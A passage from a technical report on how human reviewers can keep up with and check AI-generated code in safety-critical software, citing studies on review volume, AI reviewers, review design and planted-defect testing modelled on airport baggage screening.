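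*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what reviewers do under such pressure. It studies a mid-sized business software company whose technical director told staff in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests they merged. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools, and by April 2026 it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

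The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a human-written review comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. The total number of pull requests also grew, so the percentages understate the change. The next table converts them to counts per 100 pull requests at the start, assuming all the figures share roughly the same baseline.

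| | At the start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a human-written review comment | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

The reviewers handled more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the median reviewer still commented in only about three reviews a month and roughly doubled the number of silent approvals. A silent approval can follow a careful reading of a correct change, so it does not prove neglect. It is hard to believe, though, that the need for comments fell by almost half just as each reviewer's load doubled.

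The AI label does not seem to explain the decline. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, the AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. They were also no less likely to receive a human review. Similarly, reviewers in Khojah's experiment spent longer on code with an AI label. Review could still decline if reviewers are a little more careful with AI-written changes than with human ones, but have become less careful with every change because there are so many. A policy that only warns reviewers about AI-written code would do little about this effect of volume.

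The comparison has limits, because the company decided which pull requests to label and people may have avoided using AI for certain kinds of work. Another study found a similar difference, but in rounds of review instead of comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds of human review for AI-generated code. The study by He and colleagues found no difference in rounds.

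Reviews in open-source projects have also become less thorough, though the share of changes reviewed has fallen little. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined pull requests from 2,135 repositories belonging to AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. With accounts that submit changes in bulk excluded, people reviewed 77% to 78% of merged pull requests in early 2024. In June 2026, they reviewed 79% of those without detectable AI use and 71% of those with it. The number of comments reviewers wrote per thousand lines fell by more than half.

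| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed pull request | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Comments per pull request fell by only about a quarter, but pull requests had become much longer. In June 2026, AI-written pull requests were about 170 lines longer than the others and received the same number of comments. Reviewers seem to give each change a fairly fixed amount of attention whatever its size, which is a poor way to find faults that could be on any line.

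Comments are an imperfect measure of attention. Automatic tools now make many of the style comments that people used to make, and the line counts include generated files that nobody needs to read. The detection method also misses much AI-written code, because some tools leave no trace in the project's records, so the middle column contains some of that code. This weakens the comparison between the last two columns but doesn't affect the overall fall.

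Reviewers describe the same pattern. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 47% of respondents encountered a change that was too large in at least half of their reviews, and 60% said this happened more often than before AI-assisted programming, while 13% said less often. Another 47% to 19% split appeared on thoroughness, with the larger group saying it was now more common for them to review less thoroughly than they wanted and the smaller group saying it was less common. Respondents also felt more pressure to finish quickly. One interviewee said that colleagues "want an approval, they don't want a review".

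### Whether AI reviewers relieve the load

Many companies have responded by letting an AI system review the code first. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, and within months of the director's order, more pull requests had an AI review than a human one. The evidence that this frees human time is mixed at best.

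At Microsoft, 78% of surveyed reviewers who used AI for review thought it had improved review quality, and 68% thought it had made them faster. Yet reviewers who had used AI reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who had not. Newman and colleagues think heavy loads probably lead people to adopt the tools, which would explain the result without the tools doing harm. Still, they found no sign that using AI for review made the volume easier to manage.

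GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, may even have added to the work of maintainers, the people who decide what a project accepts. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, compared 689 maintainers of Python projects who began to receive Copilot's reviews with 1,902 who did not. After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each. Human contributors submitted more changes at first and then fewer, while submissions from automated accounts kept rising.

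The automated accounts in this study were mostly older, rule-based programs that do routine jobs such as updating a library, and AI agents accounted for under 2% of the pull requests. The longer merge times for the automated accounts' changes are therefore weak evidence about coding agents. With coding agents too, faster feedback can attract more submissions, and a person still has to decide on each one.

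### Why steady merge and revert rates prove little

Managers who worry about thinner reviews often look at what happens to the code afterwards. At He's company, the share of pull requests that people merged stayed almost flat. So did the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, usually because it caused trouble. These steady rates don't by themselves show that reviewers had been reading more closely than necessary.

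The merge rate cannot show this because it depends on the reviewers' own decisions. If they become more lenient, the rate stays high or rises. The revert rate is better evidence because it depends partly on how the code behaves, but it mixes the quality of the incoming code with the quality of the review. Suppose ten in every 100 changes contain a fault and reviewers catch 80% of these, so two faults get through. If better AI tools cut the faulty changes to five in 100 while hurried reviewers catch only 60%, two faults still get through. The revert rate would be the same in both cases, although the review had become much weaker.

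The share of changes that are reverted can fall while the number of reverts grows. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the number of reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times while the number of pull requests rose 1.8 times. The researchers also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written changes soon after merging them, by counting bug fixes from the same author in the same repository within 7 or 14 days. They found no increase relative to the number of new features, but they could not tell whether a fix concerned the same code. They seem about right to read their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and to say that reverts and quick fixes miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems that surface later.

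Meta's RADAR system approves and merges some code changes without human review, and had merged more than 331,000 by the time of the study. People reverted these changes a third as often as other changes, and the changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR accepts a change only if a statistical model scores it as low-risk and other checks find nothing wrong, and for changes written by people the default limit admits only the safest 5%. Low-risk changes would cause fewer incidents under any kind of review. The comparison shows that RADAR is good at choosing harmless changes, but does not show that its review finds faults as well as a person would.

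These measures are weaker still for safety-critical products, where escaped defects, those still in the code after review, matter most and are hardest to count. A web company notices a broken feature within hours because thousands of people are using it, and can undo the change the same day. The frozen-sensor fault might not cause trouble until years after the software reached the road, and the project's revert rate would look excellent until then.

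### A calculation for a large codebase

A recent project shows how far AI output can exceed what people can read. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's Claude models to translate Bun, a popular program he created for running and building JavaScript applications, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, and that the translation took 11 days. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. Bun is not safety-critical, and nobody claimed that people had read all of the new code before accepting it.

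At 200 lines an hour, reading 535,496 lines takes about 2,680 hours, or 243 hours a day for 11 days. If each person reads for four hours a day, which is optimistic given the advice to stop after 60 to 90 minutes, the project needs 61 people reading every day, including weekends.

But the reviewers would have to read the new code. Sumner describes the resulting pull request as adding about a million lines, nearly twice the length of the original, though some of these may not be program code. Reviewing a million lines would take about 5,000 hours. The table also shows how many people the review would take if each spent eight hours a week on it, the midpoint of the 6 to 10 hours a week that the median respondent in Newman's survey spent on review.

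| Code to read | Reading time | People reading 4 hours every day for 11 days | People reading 8 hours a week for 11 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 535,496 lines | About 2,680 hours | 61 | 213 |
| New code, about 1,000,000 lines | 5,000 hours | 114 | 398 |

Ten reviewers working eight hours a week would need more than a year to review the new code. Sumner estimated that a small team would have needed about a year to do the translation by hand, so having people review every line would cancel much of the time the AI system saved. At its fastest, Claude was writing about 1,300 lines a minute, and keeping pace would take 390 people reading 200 lines an hour.

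Sumner relied on other checks. Two more instances of Claude examined each piece of code for faults before a third applied the corrections, and the translated program had to pass Bun's existing test suite, which contains about a million checks. He also monitored the process and read some of the output himself. Translation suits this approach unusually well because the old program defines what the new one should do and the tests already exist, whereas a new brake controller has neither advantage.

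A rate of 200 lines an hour is also high for safety-critical code. At Fagan's original rates, each participant in a four-person inspection spends 8 hours preparing and almost 7 hours in meetings per thousand lines. That comes to about 59 person-hours, compared with 5 for a single reader at 200 lines an hour. Inspecting a million lines at Fagan's rates would take more than 30 person-years.

### Working out a limit

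The same arithmetic gives a limit for an ordinary project. If *L* is the number of new or changed lines a week, *k* the number of people who read each line, *r* the reading speed in lines an hour and *h* the hours a week that one person can spend reading attentively, the number of reviewers needed is

*N* = (*L* × *k*) / (*r* × *h*)

Suppose an ASIL D project has four qualified reviewers who can each spend eight hours a week on review. With one reader per line at 200 lines an hour, they can check 6,400 lines a week. If the project uses four-person inspections at Fagan's rates, the same 32 hours cover only about 550 lines. A single developer with a coding agent can produce more than that in an afternoon. The type of review that the safety standard recommends therefore affects capacity far more than a small gain in reading speed would.

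The team should replace the 200 with its own figure as soon as it has one. Embedded code that shares data with interrupts takes longer to understand than the exercises behind the published rates, and there is often no author to explain it. Rahman and colleagues, who surveyed 239 practitioners, use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on a reviewer when a change arrives without stated reasons, evidence of testing or a person who takes responsibility for it. The developer's record of where the code meets each requirement moves some of that work back to the developer. If changes often arrive without this record, the team should plan for a lower reading speed.

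Line count alone is also a poor measure of the work of reviewing a change. A requirement that the generator left out adds no lines, but the reviewer still has to notice the omission. A 50-line change meant to meet 12 requirements may take longer to check than a 300-line change meant to meet two. A sensible plan allows time for checking each requirement as well as for reading the code, based on how long the first few dozen reviews take.

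The team has to enforce its weekly limit before the code reaches the reviewers. If agents submit 10,000 lines in a week when the reviewers can check 6,400, the other 3,600 should wait, and developers should stop requesting more code until the queue shrinks. Otherwise, reviewers will probably clear the queue by reading faster. Reading 10,000 lines in the same 32 hours means about 312 lines an hour, which looks harmless in a weekly report. At three times the limit, the speed is 600 lines an hour, well past the point at which Cisco's reviewers recorded fewer defects than average.

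Some teams may prefer to spend their limited review hours on the riskiest changes. Integrity levels already offer a crude way to do this, since a project can keep its reviewers for ASIL D modules and rely more on tests for code that cannot affect safety. Choosing among changes within a high-grade module is much harder to justify. In one example that Adams and colleagues give for Meta's risk model, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause production incidents, while the other 40% are among the changes rated as safer. Missing that many may be acceptable for a social network that can undo a bad change quickly, but it would leave a large gap in a safety argument that relies on review to find omitted requirements.

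The review tool can record when each review starts and ends and how many lines it covers. A team can then send back any review that went faster than its limit or lasted much longer than 90 minutes without a break. This rule catches only obvious haste, because a tired reviewer can leave a file open for an hour without reading it carefully. But an assessor can check the records, and the team can see when there is too much code to review under the conditions in which it rated its reviewers.

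## Arranging the review so that the reviewer looks for faults

A reviewer with plenty of time can still spend all of it on the existing lines and miss what the code leaves out. The team that runs the review decides what the reviewer does before, during and after reading the code. It also decides which AI-written comments, summaries and test results the reviewer sees. Researchers have tested some of these choices on code, mostly on small programs that were not safety-critical. The rest of the evidence comes from cockpits, hospitals and online experiments.

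### Before reading: writing down what the code must do

The reviewer first sees the approved requirements and a description of the interface, but no code. They list what the function must do with particular inputs, including faulty ones. Once they save the list, the review tool opens the change. A requirement missing from the code then shows up as an entry on the list that no line of code implements. Because reviewers write the list before seeing anything the AI produced, it should help both those who trust the AI too much and those who would be misled by tidy code.

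*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the closest test of this idea. It showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. Some worked alone. Others immediately saw a simulated AI system's suggestion with an explanation, sometimes with a statement of its confidence. The rest had to choose for themselves before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. Together, these last three designs reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion at once, but people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have chosen better alone.

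Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a team should expect reviewers to dislike this step but keep it anyway. The designs also gave more help to people who enjoy effortful thinking. Choosing a low-carbohydrate ingredient is far easier than specifying a sensor check, and the participants were not experts, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to what to expect in code review. The principle of committing to an answer before seeing the machine's applies more readily to code review.

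The step slows review considerably. If the list takes ten minutes for the wheel-speed function, on top of five minutes for reading the code, the reviewer covers its 16 lines in 15 minutes, or 64 lines an hour. At that rate, the four reviewers who could check 6,400 lines a week at 200 lines an hour could check about 2,000. Code with fewer requirements per line would slow them down less.

Copying the requirements word for word into the list also defeats its purpose, so each entry should give an input and the expected result, such as "five readings in a row of 80.00 km/h: reject the fifth". Where the requirements are incomplete, the list is only as good as the reviewer's knowledge, although writing down concrete cases often exposes the gap. The reviewer should save the list before opening the developer's record of where the code meets each requirement. Otherwise, the reviewer may simply check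 the developer's answers.

### While reading: checklists, small pieces and an author who explains

Hospitals use checklists, among other measures, to make doctors think at the moment of decision. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which such measures improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their biases did. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Fagan's inspection teams could not pass a piece of work until they had verified every correction against the checklist. However, Fagan's detection rates are for the whole procedure, so they do not show how much the checklist contributed.

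The wording of checklist items probably matters a great deal. A reviewer can tick "error handling is adequate" without looking at the code, but has to find a line number to answer "which line runs when the reading has not changed for 20 ms?" In Braz's experiment, a general warning helped some developers find the flaw, so naming the kind of fault may help more. A long checklist also encourages reviewers to tick items without checking them, and they may stop looking for anything that isn't on it.

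Reviewers can keep each list short by reading the code several times for different things. Kamalı and colleagues describe the phased inspections that Knight and Myers introduced in the early 1990s, in which each phase checks one property. For embedded code, one pass might compare the code with the requirements and another might look only at timing and data shared with interrupts. Each pass takes time, so this suits a few hundred lines of ASIL D code better than a whole codebase.

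Small changes affect reading speed, and they are also easier to compare with the requirements. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes a review tool designed with 17 practitioners and proposes splitting a coding agent's change into "chunks". A chunk is the smallest set of edits that can be applied together without breaking compilation or the tests. A reviewer can ask which requirement each chunk serves. However, splitting a change can hide faults that involve more than one chunk. If one chunk contains the wheel-speed function and another contains the code that calls it, a reviewer who approves them separately may never notice that `previous` means something different in each.

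The order of the files also affects what reviewers find. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) summarises an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 people, 72 of them practitioners, each reviewed one change. The researchers altered only the position of the files, and reviewers were more likely to find a bug in a file they inspected early. Putting the file with the highest integrity level first takes no extra effort, so teams have little reason not to.

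The reviewer should also be able to question a person about the code, which for agent-written code means the developer who instructed the agent. The question should come from the reviewer's list, for example "where does the function keep the readings from the last 20 ms?" A developer who can't point to a line has either found a fault or shown that nobody understands the code yet. A general account of how the change works is less useful. Buçinca and colleagues note that people sometimes treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and don't examine its content. The reviewer should ask in conversation rather than in writing, because a developer could otherwise pass the question to the agent and relay its answer. This takes both people perhaps ten minutes per change. None of the experiments on authorship labels tested this measure.

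### A second reviewer who starts afresh

A second reviewer helps most by finding faults that the first one misses. Suppose that each finds 60% of the faults. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, and the pair would find 84%. But some faults are hard for everyone. Suppose instead that half the faults are easy and half are hard, and that each reviewer finds 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Each still finds 60% overall, but the pair now misses 1% of the easy faults and 49% of the hard ones, so together they find only 75%.

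Even that assumes both people search as hard as they would alone. Skitka's pairs of students did no better than single students in the flight simulation. Her report to NASA also describes an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone, an effect called social loafing. A second reviewer who sees that a respected colleague has already approved a change has a reason to search less carefully.

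Earlier comments can also help reviewers. Spadini and colleagues, whose experiment Tufano's paper summarises, had 85 people review code with or without existing comments and found that the comments could help them notice particular types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. Reviewers can get this help and still search independently by recording their findings separately before exchanging them.

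The exchange need not be a long meeting. Kamalı and colleagues cite Votta's finding that people find most defects while preparing alone, and an experiment by Johnson and Tjahjono that found no significant difference in defect detection between inspections with and without a meeting. Both studies are from the 1990s, when the reviewer could still question a human author. A short meeting still makes sense when the two lists reflect different readings of a requirement.

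The main drawback is that each line needs two readers, which halves the amount of code a team can review. To get more from the second reader, the team can give the two people different starting points. One could work from the requirements to the code, and the other from possible hazards, such as a locked wheel or a failed sensor, to the code that should prevent them. This is a reasonable precaution against shared blind spots, but no experiment cited here tests it directly.

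### Sign-off and personal accountability

Sign-off means that a named person approves a change and takes responsibility for it. Amazon reportedly planned to require more of it for AI-assisted changes after a series of outages in early 2026. Fortune (2026), relying on the Financial Times, reported four high-severity incidents on Amazon's retail website in one week, one of which locked shoppers out of the checkout for six hours. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Proceed with caution’* that, according to an internal email, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes.

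Amazon disputes this account and, in a published correction, called the reports of new approval requirements false. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. Amazon said that in the incident involving the tool, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. Quinn (2026) notes in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that this was the company's second such correction in three weeks. The earlier dispute concerned a 13-hour interruption to an Amazon cloud system in December 2025. GeekWire reports that Amazon denied a claim that a second incident had affected its cloud business.

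Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the rule. If Amazon's account is correct, a sign-off rule for AI-written code would not have prevented the incident, because the AI system gave advice and wrote no code. The engineer's mistake looks like an error of commission, but it would count as automation bias only if better information was available. Neither account includes data on whether sign-off catches faults. A senior engineer who has to approve everyone's AI-assisted changes may also become a bottleneck and start approving them unread.

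Experiments on accountability give mixed results. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students showed less automation bias when held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an automated aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable.

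Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found, however, that imposing accountability on professional pilots in simulated flights had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots answer for their decisions every working day, so an experimenter could add little accountability. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes the same link among students and pilots. The link doesn't prove that feeling accountable made people more careful, because careful people may feel more accountable.

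Engineers who review safety-critical code are probably more like the pilots than the students, and having them sign a form may change nothing. A team could instead ask each reviewer to explain to a colleague how they checked each requirement for a few randomly chosen changes. This makes reviewers accountable for how they checked the code as well as for signing it off, and takes perhaps half an hour a month. Making them accountable for missed defects is harder because a defect may not appear for years, although planting defects in the code shows sooner whether reviewers catch them. If the penalties for missing a defect are harsh, reviewers may protect themselves by objecting to everything, which slows the project without making the code safer.

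### AI comments before or after the human review

Tufano and colleagues tested what happens when a reviewer starts from an AI-written review. They planted 48 issues in six small programs, each available in Java and Python. Most issues concerned duplication, structure or documentation, while functional defects made up 22% of the issues in Java and 36% in Python. Twenty-nine participants, all but one of them working developers at the time, produced 72 reviews under three conditions. They started with no AI review, with a review by ChatGPT running GPT-4, or with a review that identified every planted issue. The researchers wrote this last review and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but the participants believed it was automatic.

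| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review first | Complete review first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review, average | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Confidence out of 5, average | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The researchers report that reviewers kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised. (Their averages, 7.1 issues kept out of 8.8 raised, give about 81%, so the 89% is presumably the average of the shares kept in each review.) The additional issues were mostly minor. Two experienced developers rated their severity at 1.6 on average, on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.2 for the planted issues. ChatGPT missed some serious faults, including a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

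ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. If reviewers who started from them had independently found 50% of the issues, as those without an AI review did, the final reviews would have contained about 1 − 0.58 × 0.50 = 71%, but they contained 50%. The calculation mixes an average with a median, and the gap could also arise if ChatGPT and the reviewers tended to find the same easy issues. But other results suggest that reviewers who started from ChatGPT's review searched less. They added about 4.7 issues of their own, whereas those without one found 7.7, and their comments clustered on the lines that ChatGPT had mentioned.

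The experiment was small, with 24 reviews per condition. Given the reported standard error, ChatGPT's review could have halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted issue, which would change a 50% chance to anything from 33% to 67%. The time differences were not statistically significant either, so it is safest to assume that the AI review saved no time. Reviewers had to read its comments and check them against the code.

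GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models would find more. The condition with the complete review gives some idea of the effect a better AI reviewer would have, since people kept nearly everything in the review and still took as long. But that review never omitted a planted issue. The case that matters for safety is an excellent AI review that lists nine real problems and misses a tenth that could hurt someone, because after nine good findings a reviewer has good reason to think the search is over.

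Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI review only after the human one. Their experiment did not include that order, but it matches the design in which Buçinca's participants chose before they saw the suggestion. This order adds a check but does not save time. The reviewer should save their findings before the AI comments appear, so that the team can later tell the reviewer's findings from the AI's.

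### Summaries, risk colours and highlighted code

An AI summary can steer the reviewer just as AI comments can. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using an AI assistant at WirelessCar, a Swedish company that makes software for connected cars. Ten developers each reviewed two real pull requests, one with an assistant that opened with a summary and a list of possible concerns, and one with an assistant that only answered questions. The assistant could consult the changed code, the rest of the project and the written request for the change.

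The developers generally preferred the opening summary, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. Those who knew the code well were more inclined to work alone and ask questions. But the researchers did not measure how many faults anyone found, and Buçinca's results show that people can prefer what helps them less. Another concern is that developers wanted a summary most when they knew the code least, and so would be least able to notice what it left out. One participant feared focusing on the assistant's suggestions and missing something else, and suggested reviewing the change first and then asking the assistant for any further issues.

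Heander and colleagues designed a more elaborate tool. The practitioners they worked with named trust as their most dangerous problem, because an agent presents risky and trivial code with equal confidence. The tool shows the reviewer an overview of the change, then single files, then chunks. It marks a line as riskier if programmers have rarely changed it, and a second AI system, called the judge, gives red, yellow or green lights for possible bugs and security problems.

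In a survey of 43 practitioners who watched an animated demonstration, 72% said they would use such a tool and 63% expected it to reduce their effort. The researchers discarded another 54 responses as AI-generated. Nobody used the tool on a real review, and some of the researchers work for JetBrains, which sells programming tools.

These signals would do little for the wheel-speed function. It is new, so its lines have no history of changes, and the judge could well give it a green light. The researchers accept that the judge's verdicts are the output of a language model and want the tool to present them as uncertain. The design also links each chunk to the part of the prompt it implements, which is more promising. A tool that also listed any parts of the prompt that no chunk implements would show the reviewer a missing requirement.

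Highlighting uncertain code does not always help. In an experiment reported in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), 30 programmers worked with AI-written code that had no highlights, highlights on the words and symbols the model had given the lowest probability, or highlights on those a separate model predicted a programmer would change. Highlighting the predicted changes led to faster work and more targeted edits, but the low-probability highlights gave no benefit over having none.

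Highlighting the code that the model is unsure about therefore seems to be a poor guide to where the faults are. Better highlights may help a programmer who is repairing code, but a reviewer could assume that everything unmarked is safe, just as Skitka's students missed events that their aid did not announce. Highlights also can't mark a missing check, because there is no text to highlight. If a team uses risk colours at all, it should show them after the reviewer has searched the code, or apply them to whole files to decide who reviews what.

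### Passing tests written by the same system

Passing tests also give the reviewer evidence about the code, but the value of that evidence depends on who wrote the tests. If the AI system misreads or omits a requirement, its tests are likely to contain the same mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that one function in ten omits a requirement and that correct functions always pass. If a second engineer writes tests from the requirements and they expose 90% of the omissions, about 1% of the functions that pass still omit a requirement. If the AI system's own tests expose only 20%, the figure is about 8%.

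| | Omissions that pass the tests, per 1,000 functions | Correct functions | Chance that a passing function has an omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests by a second engineer | 10 | 900 | 10 ÷ 910 = 1.1% |
| Tests by the same AI system | 80 | 900 | 80 ÷ 980 = 8.2% |

The engineer's tests cut the risk from 10% to about 1%. The system's own tests barely change it, but the reviewer sees the same green marks in both cases.

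AI-written tests plausibly make reviewers search less, but the reviewer experiments by Bertram, Khojah and Tufano did not vary who wrote the tests. Until someone runs that experiment, the review tool should show who or what wrote each test and hide the results until the reviewer has compared the code with the list. With the results hidden, the reviewer may spend time on code that fails the tests. An automatic check can avoid that by returning failing code to the developer without telling the reviewer which tests the remaining code has passed.

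### How much of the evidence comes from code

The measures that directly concern AI output have the most evidence from programmers, but only Tufano's experiment counted how many planted issues reviewers found with and without that output. The evidence for changing how the reviewer works comes largely from other fields.

| Measure | Evidence from code | Evidence from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Writing expected behaviour first | Indirect | Meal choices: less over-reliance |
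| Checklist | As one part of inspections | Medical diagnosis: better accuracy |
| Most important file first | Reviewers found more bugs in early files | |
| Second reviewer | Most defects found in individual preparation | Flight simulation: pairs no better than individuals |
| Personal accountability | None found | Helped students; imposing it did not help pilots |
| AI review before the human one | No more planted issues found, narrower search, no time saved | Wrong suggestions shown at once mislead people |
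| AI summary first | Preferences of ten developers | |
| Highlighting | Faster editing with predicted changes, no benefit from low probability | |

Based on the table, a team that includes the measures from the upper half in a safety argument should describe them as precautions and check whether they work on its own code. The table gives no reason to drop these measures.

### The wheel-speed function, step by step

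A team that combines these measures for an ASIL D module might use this order:

1. The reviewer reads the approved requirements and the interface description, and saves a list of inputs and expected results.
2. The reviewer opens the code and notes which lines produce each expected result.
3. The reviewer opens the developer's record and asks the developer about any difference.
4. The reviewer looks at the tests and at who wrote them.
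5. The reviewer saves the findings and then asks an AI system what they have missed.
6. A second reviewer, who has done the same work separately, compares findings with the first.
7. Both sign for the particular requirements they checked.

For the wheel-speed function, the list from step 1 might look like this:

| Input | Expected result |
|---|---|
| 300.00 km/h, then 300.01 km/h | Accept, then reject |
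| 80.00 km/h, then 85.00 km/h | Accept both |
| 80.00 km/h, then 85.01 km/h | Accept, then reject |
| 80.00 km/h five times in a row | Reject the fifth |
| 80.00 km/h, 200.00 km/h, 80.00 km/h | Reject the second; the third is unclear |

The fourth row comes from the requirement about frozen sensors, since five readings at intervals of 5 ms span 20 ms. The last row shows the ambiguity in "the previous one" before the reviewer has seen any code, so they can ask whoever wrote the requirements what it means.

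The reviewer discovers the missing check at step 2, when they find lines for the first three rows but none that count or time repeated readings. An alert reviewer may notice the problem at step 1 if the interface description shows that the function receives only two readings. If the reviewer misses it at both steps, the developer's record has an empty row at step 3, and a second engineer's test with five identical readings would fail at step 4.

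The developer then asks the AI system to add the check, and it puts these lines at the start of the function:

```c
static uint8_t unchanged = 0u;  /* repeats of the same reading */

if (now != previous) {
    unchanged = 0u;
} else if (unchanged < 4u) {
    unchanged++;
}
if (unchanged == 4u) {
    return false;
}
```

The function now rejects the fifth identical reading, and the second engineer's test passes. But if the controller calls the function for each of the car's four wheels in turn, all four share one counter, because a `static` variable keeps a single value across calls. When one sensor freezes, its reading raises the counter to 1, and the next wheel's changing reading sets it back to 0. The counter never reaches 4, so the controller keeps accepting the frozen sensor's readings.

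A reviewer who looks only at the correction will probably see that it does what the comment asked for. Fagan's procedure included a follow-up step for corrections, and here the reviewer has to use that step to go through the list again from the start, with a new row for one frozen sensor among three working ones.

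## Measuring reviewers with planted defects

The seven steps should expose a missing check for a frozen sensor, but a team can't tell whether they do until it counts the defects its reviewers find and the ones they miss. Ordinary project records show how many defects the reviewers reported, but not how many there were to find. If the team plants the defects itself, it knows both numbers.

### Figures that do not measure detection

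Suppose two reviewers each check the same ten changes, including the wheel-speed function. Reviewer A spends five hours, writes 30 comments about names and layout, and approves everything. Reviewer B spends two hours and writes one comment, saying that nothing in the function detects a frozen sensor. Reviewer A looks more diligent by approval time and comment count, the figures a review tool reports most readily.

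Both figures measure review activity. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) does too, comparing the amount of human review activity on AI-written and human-written pull requests. Such counts can reveal neglect, but not how many faults reviewers missed. Comment tone and revert rates cannot show that either, for the reasons given earlier. Bodkin and colleagues discuss a proposal to count escaped defects by severity. This comes closer, but the team learns about its reviewers only after the damage has appeared.

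### How airports test baggage screeners

Airport security has the same difficulty because real bombs are too rare to judge screeners by. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that airports do this to 1% to 4% of bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect something, and the system immediately tells them whether the item was a projection. If it was, they have to examine the bag again without it. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

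Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared screeners' scores on these images with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose projection scores were one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of catching the real item. But the projection scores overstated how well screeners detected real items, because screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests and a larger share of the projected ones.

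Buser and colleagues also used the airport data to measure reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from ability rather than luck. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Decisions about individuals need at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average.

Other problems have obvious counterparts in code review:

- In a study by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners thought that about a third of the images looked unrealistic, according to Buser and colleagues.
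- Average scores rose over the four years, and the data cannot show whether screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the images.
- Screeners may assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no projection.
- The system kept no usable record of false alarms, so a sharp-eyed screener and one who suspects everything could get the same score.

People miss more of what they seldom see, so planting defects may itself improve detection by making faults less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among L shapes, with a T in one display out of ten. When the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T and gave feedback after each, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare. In a later experiment with two kinds of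 target, the benefit depended on how often each kind appeared in the extra displays. Finding letters is very different from reading code, but the result suggests that a team planting only visible slips would help its reviewers find visible slips and do little to help them notice omissions.

### Choosing the defects

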